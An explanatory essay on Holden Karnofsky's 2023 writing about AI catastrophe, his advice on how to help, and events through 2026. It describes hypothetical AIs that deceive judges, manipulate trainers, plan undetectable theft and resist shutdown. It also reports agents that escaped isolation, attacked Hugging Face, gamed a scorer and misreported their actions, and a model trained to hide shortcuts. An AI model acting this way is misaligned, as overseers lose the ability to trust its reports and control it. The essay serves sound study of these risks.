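# Cold Takes in 2023: Holden Karnofsky on AI catastrophe, how to help, and whether to pause

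## The blog's last year and the dangers it described

Cold Takes is the blog of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and ran GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. GiveWell searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that became a leading funder of work on the dangers of advanced AI. He started the blog in July 2021 and wrote there about utopias, hunter-gatherers, sports and the Beach Boys. Readers know it mainly for the "most important century" series, in which he argued that advanced AI could speed up science and technology so much that this century becomes the most important one humanity ever has. He chose the name because most posts sat for at least a month before he published them, he explains in the blog's *About (+highlights)*.

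The blog's output fell steeply well before it stopped. The archive of Cold Takes lists more than sixty posts for the second half of 2021, about thirty for 2022 and seven for 2023. All seven appeared between 5 January and 28 February and concern AI: an overview of the issues it raises, a story of how it could go wrong, four pieces of advice on how to help, and a short note on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. One more post, *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, followed on 18 January 2024, and the archive contained nothing later as of August 2026. That post lists job openings, and near the top Karnofsky says that he is no longer prioritizing the blog and has spent the past year mostly on international standards for AI. In a guide on Cold Takes, he had hoped to publish an updated piece on government policy within months, but it never appeared there. He published his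 other big arguments of 2023 on discussion forums: "Success without dignity," "We're Not Ready" and a dialogue with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares.

In 2023 Karnofsky went on leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety. He later became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and then joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Before he joined Anthropic, he disclosed in the January 2024 post that he is married to its president and that through her he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These ties matter when he discusses what AI companies should do, though his writing from early 2023 does not flatter them.

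### A catastrophe in a world like today's

Karnofsky described the danger most fully in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, posted on Cold Takes on 13 January 2023. The post assumes a forecast from the earlier series about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the largest economic shifts in history did, mainly by speeding up science and technology. He thought such AI would more likely than not arrive this century, and saw a more than 10% chance that it would arrive within about 15 years.

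The post also relies on a method he calls nearcasting, which means asking strategic questions about transformative AI as if it arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. He noted that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) ranged from about 1% to about 99%, which is unsurprising when nobody knows when the technology will come or how much safety research will precede it. Nearcasting fixes those unknowns at their present values. He compares it to looking at where a ship is pointed now before guessing where it will end up. The method overstates the danger if the world prepares a great deal in the meantime, and in the post's scenario the world prepares very little.

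The story opens with companies deploying customer service chatbots that sometimes invent facts about products, explain how to do illegal things or insult people. Developers set up situations that provoke the bad answers, penalize those answers and reinforce better ones. If they overdo the penalties, the bot refuses legitimate questions. These faults become rare, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety, because nobody can sell a product that misbehaves. Karnofsky said that the story up to this point more or less described what was already happening.

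Then AI systems improve until one of them is often about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. They find better AI algorithms and design better chips, but do much less safety research. Companies give AIs open-ended instructions, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones, and reinforce whatever human judges think succeeded. Judges who are mistaken or fooled reward the wrong behavior, so this training will sometimes reward AIs for fooling them. In later, stranger incidents, one AI fakes the data in a write-up of a supposedly better algorithm, another breaks into bank accounts after being told to make money, and others manipulate the emotions of the people who train them.

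Developers respond as they did with the chatbots, and again the incidents become rarer. But developers can only penalize thefts they detect, whether immediately or a month later. So on Karnofsky's account, the training pushes systems away from stealing at every opportunity and toward planning far ahead for chances to steal and get away with it permanently. Since humans might always go back and punish an old offense, a system would be safest if humans could no longer punish anything.

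He calls the measurement difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his competitors were caught doping, and who was found years later to have also doped. If developers change the training and then see fewer deceptive acts, the system may have become less deceptive, or it may have become better at deceiving. It may also have learned to predict when it would get caught and to behave well only then, which he concedes would be useful if audits were common enough. He also describes a King Lear problem, named after the king who learned what his daughters were like only after he had handed over his kingdom. Similarly, no test that humans run while they are in charge can establish how a system will behave once they no longer are.

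Karnofsky then turns the story into an argument between two people, A and B. A is delighted that the company can soon build a model ten times as big as the state of the art. B fears that this will lead to AI defeating humanity. A points to a chart showing that incidents fall sharply as models get more powerful, and proposes extending the line until it reaches essentially zero. B replies that cleverer and more patient systems would produce the same chart. B adds that researchers spent a week examining an AI that had stolen money and could not explain why it did so.

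A and B disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. A asks for evidence that the systems are hiding something, while B thinks a company imposing a risk on the whole world should first show that the risk is low. A never refutes this, and rejects B's practical proposals because of the competition, arguing that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful company, regulation would give it to other countries, and better security or a bigger safety budget would take time. Each refusal is defensible given what rivals would do, but together they mean that nobody slows down.

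Deployment continues, and the strong warnings come only once AI systems manage company finances, help draft laws and run fleets of drones. Tools for reading the inside of an AI system (Karnofsky's "digital neuroscience") begin to suggest that a typical system seeks as much power as it can take undetected, but people dispute the readings. A huge bank theft succeeds because AIs at the bank disabled its security, apparently after coordinating with the thief in code. A party for the rights of AIs takes over a small country. Many people now demand a halt, but by the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, developers have greatly improved the AI behind it. The story ends in AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems rather than humans determine what happens in the world. Karnofsky leaves open whether people die or live on without a say. He also thought progress might be too fast for even this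 many warnings.

### If the AI behaves as intended

Right after the story, Karnofsky told Cold Takes readers that misaligned AI might turn out to be "pretty much a non-issue" and that he did not consider his case for concern "anywhere near watertight." Training by approval and disapproval might produce systems that act as people would want if they knew everything the AI knows, especially if developers make few errors in their feedback. The weakest step in the case for concern is from occasionally rewarding deception to producing a system with ambitious aims of its own. It is nearly a truism that imperfect judges sometimes reward deception. But any claim about what a network learns from those rewards is a guess about how training generalizes, and the answer might depend on details that nobody could specify in 2023.

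Karnofsky thought AI could still lead to disaster in many ways even if AI systems behave well. An authoritarian government could build or steal a leading model and use it to defeat its enemies and keep its ruler alive and in power indefinitely. Companies could sell AI to anyone who pays, and their customers could flood the world with propaganda agents or develop weapons that no one can defend against, though he admitted in a footnote that he had no idea whether such weapons are possible. Scientists might rush to create digital people, meaning computer simulations of human minds, and treat them as property.

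A week earlier, on 5 January, Karnofsky had covered such problems more systematically in the Cold Takes post *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He listed only issues where the way people handle transformative AI could make the future dramatically and lastingly different. He chose this criterion in response to the reasonable-sounding view that AI will bring the same future sooner and so calls for no special preparation.

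Power imbalances are the most familiar of these dangers. If AI packs hundreds of years of research into a few months, a country that is a few months ahead is effectively centuries ahead in technology. Karnofsky compared this to the handful of small European states that took over much of the world. Equally matched countries might agree beforehand to share what they gain, though he did not know how anyone would enforce the deal. Spreading the technology too widely and too quickly could also be dangerous, for instance if it lets anyone with basic training in biology kill millions.

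The order in which AI applications arrive could also matter, because powerful persuasion tools might cause wide dysfunction before AI does much for science. New life forms would strain ethics and law. If someone can copy a digital mind billions of times and every copy has a vote, then either copying or voting needs a limit. Some policies and norms might persist through the whole transition, so a society that starts with strong protections for animals might still have them afterward. Karnofsky was less convinced by setting up a basic income ahead of mass unemployment, because he doubted it would be easier to pass in advance than once the unemployment was real. Change might also be too fast for human society to adapt to, in which case agreements to slow down would help with everything else on the list.

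He still put misalignment first, because he thought AI takeover was a significant risk by default and would make the other issues hardly matter. But much of his reasoning concerns how little anyone could usefully say about those issues. He felt most confident in two broad ideas, that it is bad if AI systems defeat humanity and good if good decision-makers make the key decisions. He found the second hard to act on when two companies each say they must build transformative AI before the other. Urging the US government to compete could produce a careless national project and provoke other countries into starting their own. He suggested giving more trust to people who would hurt their own chances of leading in order to reduce everyone's risk, and he worried about the temptation to overrate people like oneself. That worry applies to Karnofsky too, since he is married to the president of one of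 the competing companies.

So the ranking is partly a judgment about which problems people can work on and which they neglect. Someone could accept most of Karnofsky's premises but rank the problems differently if they thought it was easier than he did to write good rules for digital minds or to prevent concentrations of power.

### From Bing Chat to the Hugging Face attack

Within weeks of the story, a real chatbot was threatening users and calling them liars. It was a test version of a new Bing that Microsoft had released, and it insisted that it was in love with one user, then argued when he said that he loved his wife. On 28 February, Karnofsky asked in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* whether these were the first signs of the dangers he had described, and answered yes and no. He had no access to the system and relied on tweets and articles.

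On the "no" side, he doubted that Microsoft's training left the chatbot much room to develop goals. More likely it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and it had perhaps received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, which would be straightforward to fix. The chatbot itself posed no risk of global catastrophe. On the "yes" side, he was concerned that a company can spend huge sums training a system to predict the next word, end up with something polite or hostile, and only be able to guess why. Nobody had a clear explanation for Bing's behavior, yet companies were racing to build bigger systems. He expected the chatbot to act less weird over time, and warned that the improvement "might even provide false reassurance."

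By late 2026 something like A's chart existed. That December, the testing firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a measure of reward hacking, where an AI finds a shortcut that fools the scoring system instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Cawley (2026) reported similar findings in TechRadar, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, under the line "The end of reward hacking?" The differences between companies suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce measured cheating. A low rate on a test doesn't show whether they have done as much about unmeasured cheating, which is B's question.

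A training run at Google comes closer to testing the mechanism. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% tracks the shortcuts themselves, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts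 stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

This resembles Karnofsky's fear that developers would punish the visible sign of misconduct and remove the sign but not the conduct. But Google penalized the model for describing misconduct, while the companies in his story punish the misconduct itself. The results don't require a model that plans ahead or reasons about its overseers, since simply reinforcing reasoning that doesn't mention shortcuts would produce them. Google's researchers also detected the change by checking the finished solutions, whereas his story requires every measurement to fail at once. The run is good evidence that training can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but very little evidence that this grows into long-range scheming.

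There is now a real case to compare with the strong warning signs. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation organization METR. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together to fool the automated scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts that the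 investigators evaluated contained small falsifications by agents about their own actions.

The investigation was limited because Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the material, and lacked data on a small fraction of the relevant activity. Even so, their findings greatly changed the understanding of the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the earlier belief was that one or two agents had carried it out.

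Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had years earlier given Karnofsky a favorite analogy, in which an eight-year-old heir must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company and cannot tell the honest applicants from the schemers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one, because later groups of agents could cover their tracks better. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that the researchers also doubted that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat.

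Secret coordination among AIs to break into somebody's computers is close to the bank theft in Karnofsky's story, but the motives are much less alike. His thieves divide the money and spend it on their own aims, while OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test and aimed their deception at a scoring program (though Cotra points out that the same tricks affected records that humans might read). Investigators could also read the agents' messages and reasoning, and they published their account on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, with humans still firmly in charge of the company. The warning therefore came earlier than Karnofsky imagined. His story fits better with what happened next, because development continued. By December OpenAI had a newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list.

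## What he advised individuals, AI companies and governments to do

In Karnofsky's failure story, competition keeps anyone from slowing down. His advice from early 2023 starts from four things he thought could change this, which he summarized on 10 February in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*.

Alignment researchers look for ways to build AI that has no unintended aims but is still powerful enough to compete with the best systems. Karnofsky saw hope in reading an AI's aims directly from its inner workings, limiting what it knows or how far ahead it plans, and having AI systems check one another. These methods only need to work for the first very capable systems, which people can then use to do far more safety research.

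Standards and monitoring means shared rules on when an AI system is too dangerous to build or release, with checks on compliance. Karnofsky imagined a few leading companies promising not to release anything they couldn't convincingly show to be safe. Recruits and investors would then press newer companies to do the same, and governments could later put similar rules into law and treaties. Such rules would allow more time, and they would also give companies a financial reason to get better at safety, because they couldn't sell a system until they had shown it to be safe.

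Strong security protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies them can run the system. Without strong security, a thief could recklessly deploy a system that a careful company had taken its time over. The last item is successful, careful AI projects. A company near the front could warn the world about dangers in its own systems, lobby for standards, and buy rivals or give them profits in exchange for control over what they deploy. Karnofsky admitted that "successful" and "careful" are arguably contradictory, since most of these actions do little to help a company stay ahead.

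### Messages that help and messages that backfire

Karnofsky thought almost anyone could help by explaining the risks to other people, but that it was easy to do this badly. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, posted on 25 January 2023, he imagined someone trying to get a friend to worry about AI. The friend first has to accept that AI could be enormously powerful, which is easier to grasp than why it could be dangerous. The friend takes in only the first point and sets out to help the right country build it first. Karnofsky called this the competition frame, in which the main question is who gets there first, and contrasted it with the caution frame, in which the main worry is that a race could leave everyone worse off. He said he had seen people react as the friend did in several significant cases, which he wouldn't name, and he worried most about national security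 officials.

He therefore had doubts about telling people only that powerful AI matters and may come soon, or only that it is dangerous in some unspecified way. People with a vague idea of the danger might also relax too early, once the problems they can see go away. He wanted people to explain these ideas instead:

- Misaligned AI could come into conflict with all humans, including the people who built it, so winning the race might not help.
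- AI systems could behave deceptively, so reassuring tests might mislead.
- AI projects should have to show that a powerful system is safe before they deploy it.
- Alignment research is good for society, and people who can do it mostly should.
- Companies and other institutions may need to act in unusual ways, such as putting humanity ahead of shareholders.
- The world isn't ready for transformative AI, and by default it would be better to slow everything down.

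Karnofsky's own "most important century" series had spread the message that AI could be a huge deal soon. He said in a footnote that he chose a title about a century partly because a long time frame would excite the wrong people less. He also said that he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. He wasn't sure he had got the tradeoffs right.

He asked communicators to try to explain AI risk well enough that listeners could hold a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, and he preferred repeated conversations to viral posts. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this asked too much. One of them, Henry Howard, complained that the post relied on five or ten others as prerequisites. Another proposed a shorter message: AI could be very powerful, building it too quickly could be dangerous, so society should fund much more safety research first. That message might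 well discourage a race, but it leaves out deception, the idea people would need once incidents became rarer. Karnofsky agreed with a third reader that detail can also mislead, because someone who learns about one specific way for AI to go wrong may think the problem is solved when developers fix it.

### Jobs in 2023 and in 2024

Karnofsky expected people to do the most good through a full-time job, because they are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else. In February 2023, he listed a wide range of work they could do.

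| Work | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Research and engineering on AI safety | Technical ability, though not necessarily a background in AI |
| Information security | Security expertise, or willingness to start in a junior role |
| Other roles at AI companies | General skills, and a judgment that the company does more good than harm |
| Government and the think tanks that advise it | General skills, and patience, since results probably take a long time |
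| Political campaigns | General skills, and a clear view of which politicians to help |
| Forecasting | A strong track record, which people can build part-time |
| Helping others learn about the issues and find such jobs | Varied, often general skills |
| Projects that barely exist yet, such as writing safety standards | The ability to work with almost no guidance |

He thought security was especially neglected, and that one more good person there might help as much as one more in alignment research. Newcomers could learn from a large existing profession. But he doubted that companies could solve the problem just by hiring from it, because they must protect software, which is easy to copy and might one day be valuable enough that a state would make every effort to steal it. He also wanted more threat assessment research. In this work, researchers deliberately and carefully train an AI to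 deceive people, much as medical researchers give mice cancer, so that they can study how deception arises and whether safety methods remove it.

For people who weren't ready to switch careers, he suggested exploring possible jobs, learning how current AI systems work, and building up the savings and the psychological and social freedom to move later. He saw few obvious places to donate, but would consider setting money aside for future opportunities, perhaps in investments that would grow a lot if AI became much more capable. He generally advised people to "jog, don't sprint," and work about as hard as they would at any other job. He had seen people put everything into the work, and thought it damaged their mental health and their judgment. Good judgment matters a lot in this field because well-meant work can do harm.

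By January 2024 the opportunities had changed a lot. A year earlier he had recommended writing safety standards only to readers who would instantly think "That's me." Karnofsky now listed established employers with clear goals, many of which needed ordinary software engineers. They were the UK AI Safety Institute, three organizations that place fellows in US policy jobs, the companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR. Much of their work fitted into a path with four steps:

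1. Teams develop evals, which are tests of what an AI system can do, such as whether it can describe in detail how to build a bioweapon.
2. Companies or regulators make it normal to run these tests on every leading system.
3. A worrying result triggers required protections, such as safeguards against misuse and security against theft.
4. Governments build an international regime that reliably enforces such rules while safe AI goes ahead.

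The third step looks the hardest, because he conceded that the most dangerous abilities might require protections that nobody yet knows how to provide. He also thought that companies policing themselves was a good start but not enough in the long run. To choose which employers to list, he mostly looked for AI-focused organizations with at least ten openings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and he added METR because he advised it. This method favors big employers, including the AI companies, so a place on the list is weaker evidence of how much good an organization does than it might seem.

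### What companies should prepare for

In *What AI companies can do today to help*, a Cold Takes post from 20 February 2023, Karnofsky mostly advised companies to get ready for decisions that would cost them money. He said more than one company had made a serious effort at each thing he recommended, but he didn't name the companies.

He wanted AI companies to have security well beyond what a business would normally pay for. Security strong enough for very high-stakes AI could take years to build, so he advised companies to start before they needed it and to hire some people to experiment with unusual setups.

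He also wanted less hype, and thought that by default companies should release fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers. Alignment research, standards and security were all at an early stage, and a surge of investment could bring in many careless competitors. Some people said it was too late to avoid hype, but he replied that media attention fades quickly and that investment still had a lot of room to grow. He doubted others' claim that hype was useful for showing the public what was coming, since people learn from a demo that AI is powerful but learn little about why it might deceive its makers. He treated all this as a best guess, and noted that if powerful AI arrived later, the transition might be faster and more chaotic, because there would be more computers to run copies of the first powerful systems. He still preferred delay, mainly because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative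 AI within ten years.

He wanted AI companies to be able to hold back a profitable but dangerous product. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for doing this, and they can replace the board, which can replace the chief executive. A public benefit corporation has more legal freedom to consider society's interests, and a nonprofit can control a for-profit company. These structures allow unprofitable choices but don't ensure that leaders make them, so he also wanted companies to invest in executives and board members who could make hard decisions well.

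Karnofsky also advised companies to decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would notify if they thought a model was dangerous, and what they would do with AI that could do most human work. He wouldn't want to run a company that was holding back a lucrative model while angry employees asked about the value of their shares, and some might leak dangerous information. He suggested choosing staff and investors who would probably support such decisions, and telling them early what might be coming.

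He thought companies should make commitments about all this, but that these "should generally be non-binding" because nobody can predict the future well enough to write good binding ones. Having made a promise would still make a company more likely to do the right thing when that is difficult. This is plausible as long as employees, customers or journalists care about the promise. But a promise offers the least protection in a close race, when the company has the strongest reason to decide that circumstances have changed. Several companies later adopted published policies that tested this.

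Karnofsky was less excited about some things that companies present as good for society. He didn't object to stopping people from making pornography or misleading images with AI, but he didn't think it did much to reduce the largest risks. He worried that open release of models would add to hype and make standards harder to enforce, and that in the long run it would put something more powerful than nuclear weapons in everyone's hands. In the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, he judged open release mostly negative, or at best neutral, for the risks that concerned him most. On Cold Takes he wrote only that he didn't tend to think it highly beneficial, so he seems to have softened the text. When a company presented a decision as public-spirited, he often asked himself whether wanting to sell its product would be enough to justify it. That would be enough to justify making a chatbot polite,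 for example, so a company would do it anyway.

He also thought that companies generally shouldn't try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. This surprised Sam Ward, a LessWrong reader who agreed with nearly everything else. Ward argued that governments have at least some incentive to protect the public, while corporations from the East India Company to tobacco firms have ignored the harm they did to others. Karnofsky replied that there was truth in this, but that premature government involvement had big downsides too.

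### Why he wanted governments to wait

He explained those downsides four days later in the Cold Takes post *How major governments can help with the most important century*. He feared above all that officials who learned how powerful AI could be would try to build it before other countries did. He also considered governments "stickier" than companies, meaning they have a harder time dropping rules and projects that no longer make sense. He added that even a very influential person can't easily predict how a government will respond to a warning.

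His first suggestion for governments was to avoid premature action, such as more research on making AI capable. Meanwhile, he wanted them to hire and train people who understand the most serious risks, and voters to keep terrible people out of power. His top concrete suggestion was to gather intelligence on AI in other countries. He argued that a government needs to know if a rival is close to deploying something dangerous, and that if no rival is close, it can avoid a paranoid race. He wanted governments to fund alignment research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, which together spend over $10 billion a year. He also suggested that they keep options open for future monitoring, build relationships with leading researchers, and help AI companies with security.

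This fits awkwardly with his hopes for standards, which ultimately depend on governments to enforce them. His reason for waiting was that nobody yet had good standards to enforce, and a bad early law might be hard to remove. But a government that waits may have few experts and little authority when it needs them, and his list only partly addresses this. He was already more open to regulation by October 2023. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 and published that October, he said he saw no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy.

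Even then, he thought companies were easier to influence. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy had persuaded many food companies to promise cage-free eggs, often after a handful of protesters turned up, and he put compliance at about 50% or perhaps more. He thought people could get AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures in a similar way. The comparison is encouraging for such measures, but it isn't much help in judging whether a company would stop training, which could put it behind its competitors.

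### The same four plays in June

Karnofsky repeated his advice almost unchanged on 6 June 2023 in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He used the same four categories, referred readers to the Cold Takes posts for details, and described the content as not novel. He went through the list again in a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours.

He mostly added an argument for spreading the effort. He preferred "playbook" to "plan" because a plan suggests that everyone fails unless several difficult things all go right. He thought that a little success with any of the four would help a little, even if the others went badly, and that great success with any of the first three could put the world in a very good position. He saw only a far-fetched way for the fourth, security, to do the same.

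Under the standards he described, a developer whose AI seemed able to copy itself and survive on its own in the outside world couldn't deploy it or train a much larger one without strong evidence of security and alignment. He expected early versions of the standards to be voluntary and easy to game, but thought they would still change behavior. A footnote quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas he drew on heavily, on how short the resulting delay might be. If the effective computing power behind AI grows fourfold each year, a company that ignores the standard and has one-sixteenth of the leaders' resources reaches their present level within two years (4 × 4 = 16). Rules that cover most of an industry can hold back nuclear power for decades, but they might delay AI by only months or a couple of years.

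### Whether to work at a leading AI company

Karnofsky's most contested advice concerns jobs at AI companies. In February 2023 he called it "a pretty reasonable take" that people who join in roles outside safety and security do more harm than good by speeding up dangerous AI. The case for joining depended on whether the particular company would handle powerful AI better than others. He generally advised against taking such a job mainly to influence the company from within. In the Playbook, he called helping AI companies the "trickiest and highest-downside" item on his list, because until AI is dangerous, a company can always argue that it must move fast now so that it can do good later.

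He was much more positive in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, about six months after he joined Anthropic. He said that a few years before, he hadn't been sure a company could stay at the front and still prioritize safety, but he thought Anthropic was doing both. He thought such a company could develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, put pressure on rivals by attracting recruits who care about safety, and publish what it learns from running the most powerful models. He didn't think everyone should work there. He added that neutrality is part of the appeal of a nonprofit job, but that he had already lost it by being married to Anthropic's president.

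His main argument was that many of the people building AI didn't believe in the risks or didn't care about them, so the AI race wasn't a coordination problem in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody wants to go first. If everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly and the remaining companies to welcome their absence. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that things had been different around 2019, when fewer companies were competing and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed up to a point. He would have liked a slowdown in 2025, but thought people would have done little with the extra time around 2019.

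On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, drew the opposite conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of shipping the next model. He recalled that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He also rejected the argument that one company or country has to win because the others would be worse, since he thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely.

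Bengio and Karnofsky both wanted AI to slow down, so they differ mainly on what people achieve by leaving AI companies. Karnofsky's estimate that departures would slow AI slightly is a personal judgment from someone with a large financial stake in Anthropic, though investors seem unlikely to abandon AI because some safety researchers quit. Bengio also wants these people to work elsewhere, for instance at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, which the governments of Canada and Germany had just backed with more than $200 million. If outside groups can use such people well, leaving could be right even if it doesn't slow the race. Karnofsky accepts that outside groups can do just as much good, so a safety researcher's choice depends a lot on the two jobs on offer.

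Newer evidence suggests that at least part of the industry has a coordination problem, which weakens Karnofsky's position somewhat. According to Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches to the UN Security Council that were very similar to his own call to slow down, although he doubted that their actions matched. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks before, described many safety researchers who felt that their companies were trapped in a race (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). He noted that companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust liability. But any agreement would still have to deal with the companies and countries that don't want to slow down.

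People who stay at an AI company can still speak out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when another Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about catastrophe, key staff members who stayed publicly endorsed the warning. It is less certain that their employer can use its position well. In the Playbook, Karnofsky hoped that a careful company with a lead of several months could use it to do a huge amount of automated safety research. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thought Anthropic had probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expected its lead to be less than a month.

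Benton moved to METR because he thought the public wouldn't support restraint while only the companies could see how fast their systems were improving. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had just shown how much outsiders can find out, but METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access.

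## How likely is it that humanity avoids AI takeover?

Karnofsky's advice assumes that partial success with safety research, standards or security would noticeably improve humanity's chances. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought the chances were too poor for partial success to make a noticeable difference. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and Soares is now its president. Karnofsky answered them in two forum posts in March 2023. In one, he examines a single reason for Soares's pessimism, and in the other, he describes how things could turn out well even if people handle AI badly.

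### Whether research ability brings dangerous aims

In late 2022 Soares read drafts of the Cold Takes series on AI risk and told Karnofsky that he had left out a key difficulty. They argued about it on Slack, and then Karnofsky wrote a summary, which they revised until both were reasonably happy with it. Karnofsky published it as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, with notes on how far Soares endorsed each account of his views.

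They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower humans, pursues convergent instrumental subgoals, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously unintended or dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. Convergent instrumental subgoals are aims that help with almost any other goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding being switched off. For example, an AI would do better at curing cancer or making paperclips if nobody shut it down. They also agreed that training an AI as the companies in Karnofsky's failure story do, by rewarding whatever looks like success, would probably produce a dangerous AI.

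To find out where he and Soares differed, Karnofsky proposed a training method that he considered unusually safe. Developers build a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and train it to predict text. Karnofsky and Soares assumed that this training would make it able to do the work of a top alignment researcher, well enough to mostly solve alignment by itself. The developers then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) to make it act exactly as one researcher, Alice, would. Alice would never release a bioweapon, and both men thought a fully faithful imitation of her should be safe. Karnofsky thought that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, humanity might get lucky with more realistic methods, but that if the chance was 10% or less, people would need big advances first.

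Soares thought the method would very probably fail. Early in training, the model learns shallow facts, such as that Alice's favorite color is blue, or that she examines one neuron in a network after another. These facts stop helping when Alice reaches the edge of human knowledge. Suppose she has decoded every neuron and must work out how they fit together. Her plan doesn't cover the next step, so a model that only copies her habits will act aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again. To predict what she does, it needs the general strategies she relies on, such as getting a full picture of the problem, gaining knowledge that may be useful later, and finding and removing obstacles. These strategies are convergent instrumental subgoals, and Soares thought an AI couldn't do important original research without a lot of them.

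One of these moves is reflection, in which a researcher who gets stuck asks what they are trying to do and why. Soares thought it was hard to separate changing a research plan to fit one's goals from changing the goals themselves. Someone might think hard about a thing they have always valued, for example, and decide they don't care about it after all. He meant that the AI develops new concepts and ways of thinking, as human researchers do, not that it rewrites its own code. It could end up with aims that nobody chose. Developers can't just turn reflection off, because it is part of how the AI keeps making progress beyond its training.

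Soares thought the model would learn Alice's skill without her decency because the training text is full of people pursuing these subgoals but rarely reveals why decent people refrain from terrible acts. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would someone who secretly planned to turn the world into paperclips, since random murders wouldn't help. The model can therefore predict her behavior well while badly misunderstanding her values. In unfamiliar situations, an AI that pursues a subgoal clumsily can notice that it isn't gaining knowledge or power, and correct itself. Nothing similar corrects a faulty restraint, and because restraints get in the way of most goals, the AI has a constant reason to look for loopholes. Soares was about 85% confident that an AI trained this way would become dangerous well before it became reliably decent, unless it stayed useless. He was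 even more pessimistic overall, because he saw several other difficulties that could each cause disaster on their own.

Karnofsky found this plausible but much less likely. He thought a realistic amount of training might teach an AI not to do egregiously awful things, which is a much smaller task than teaching it everything people value. He also thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many ways and reflecting little. He suspected the disagreement about what research requires mattered more. If good research did take an AI far from anything in its training, he would also be much less confident that its restraint would hold.

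Soares said his confidence came from a sort of game he played against himself. He would propose a way for the AI to go wrong, look for something in its training that would have prevented this, and then try to find a way around that. Karnofsky didn't trust that Soares had thought it through as well as Soares believed. Karnofsky also thought, though he was very unsure, that several machine learning researchers had understood the intuition and rejected it. Both men relied mostly on their own sense of how research works.

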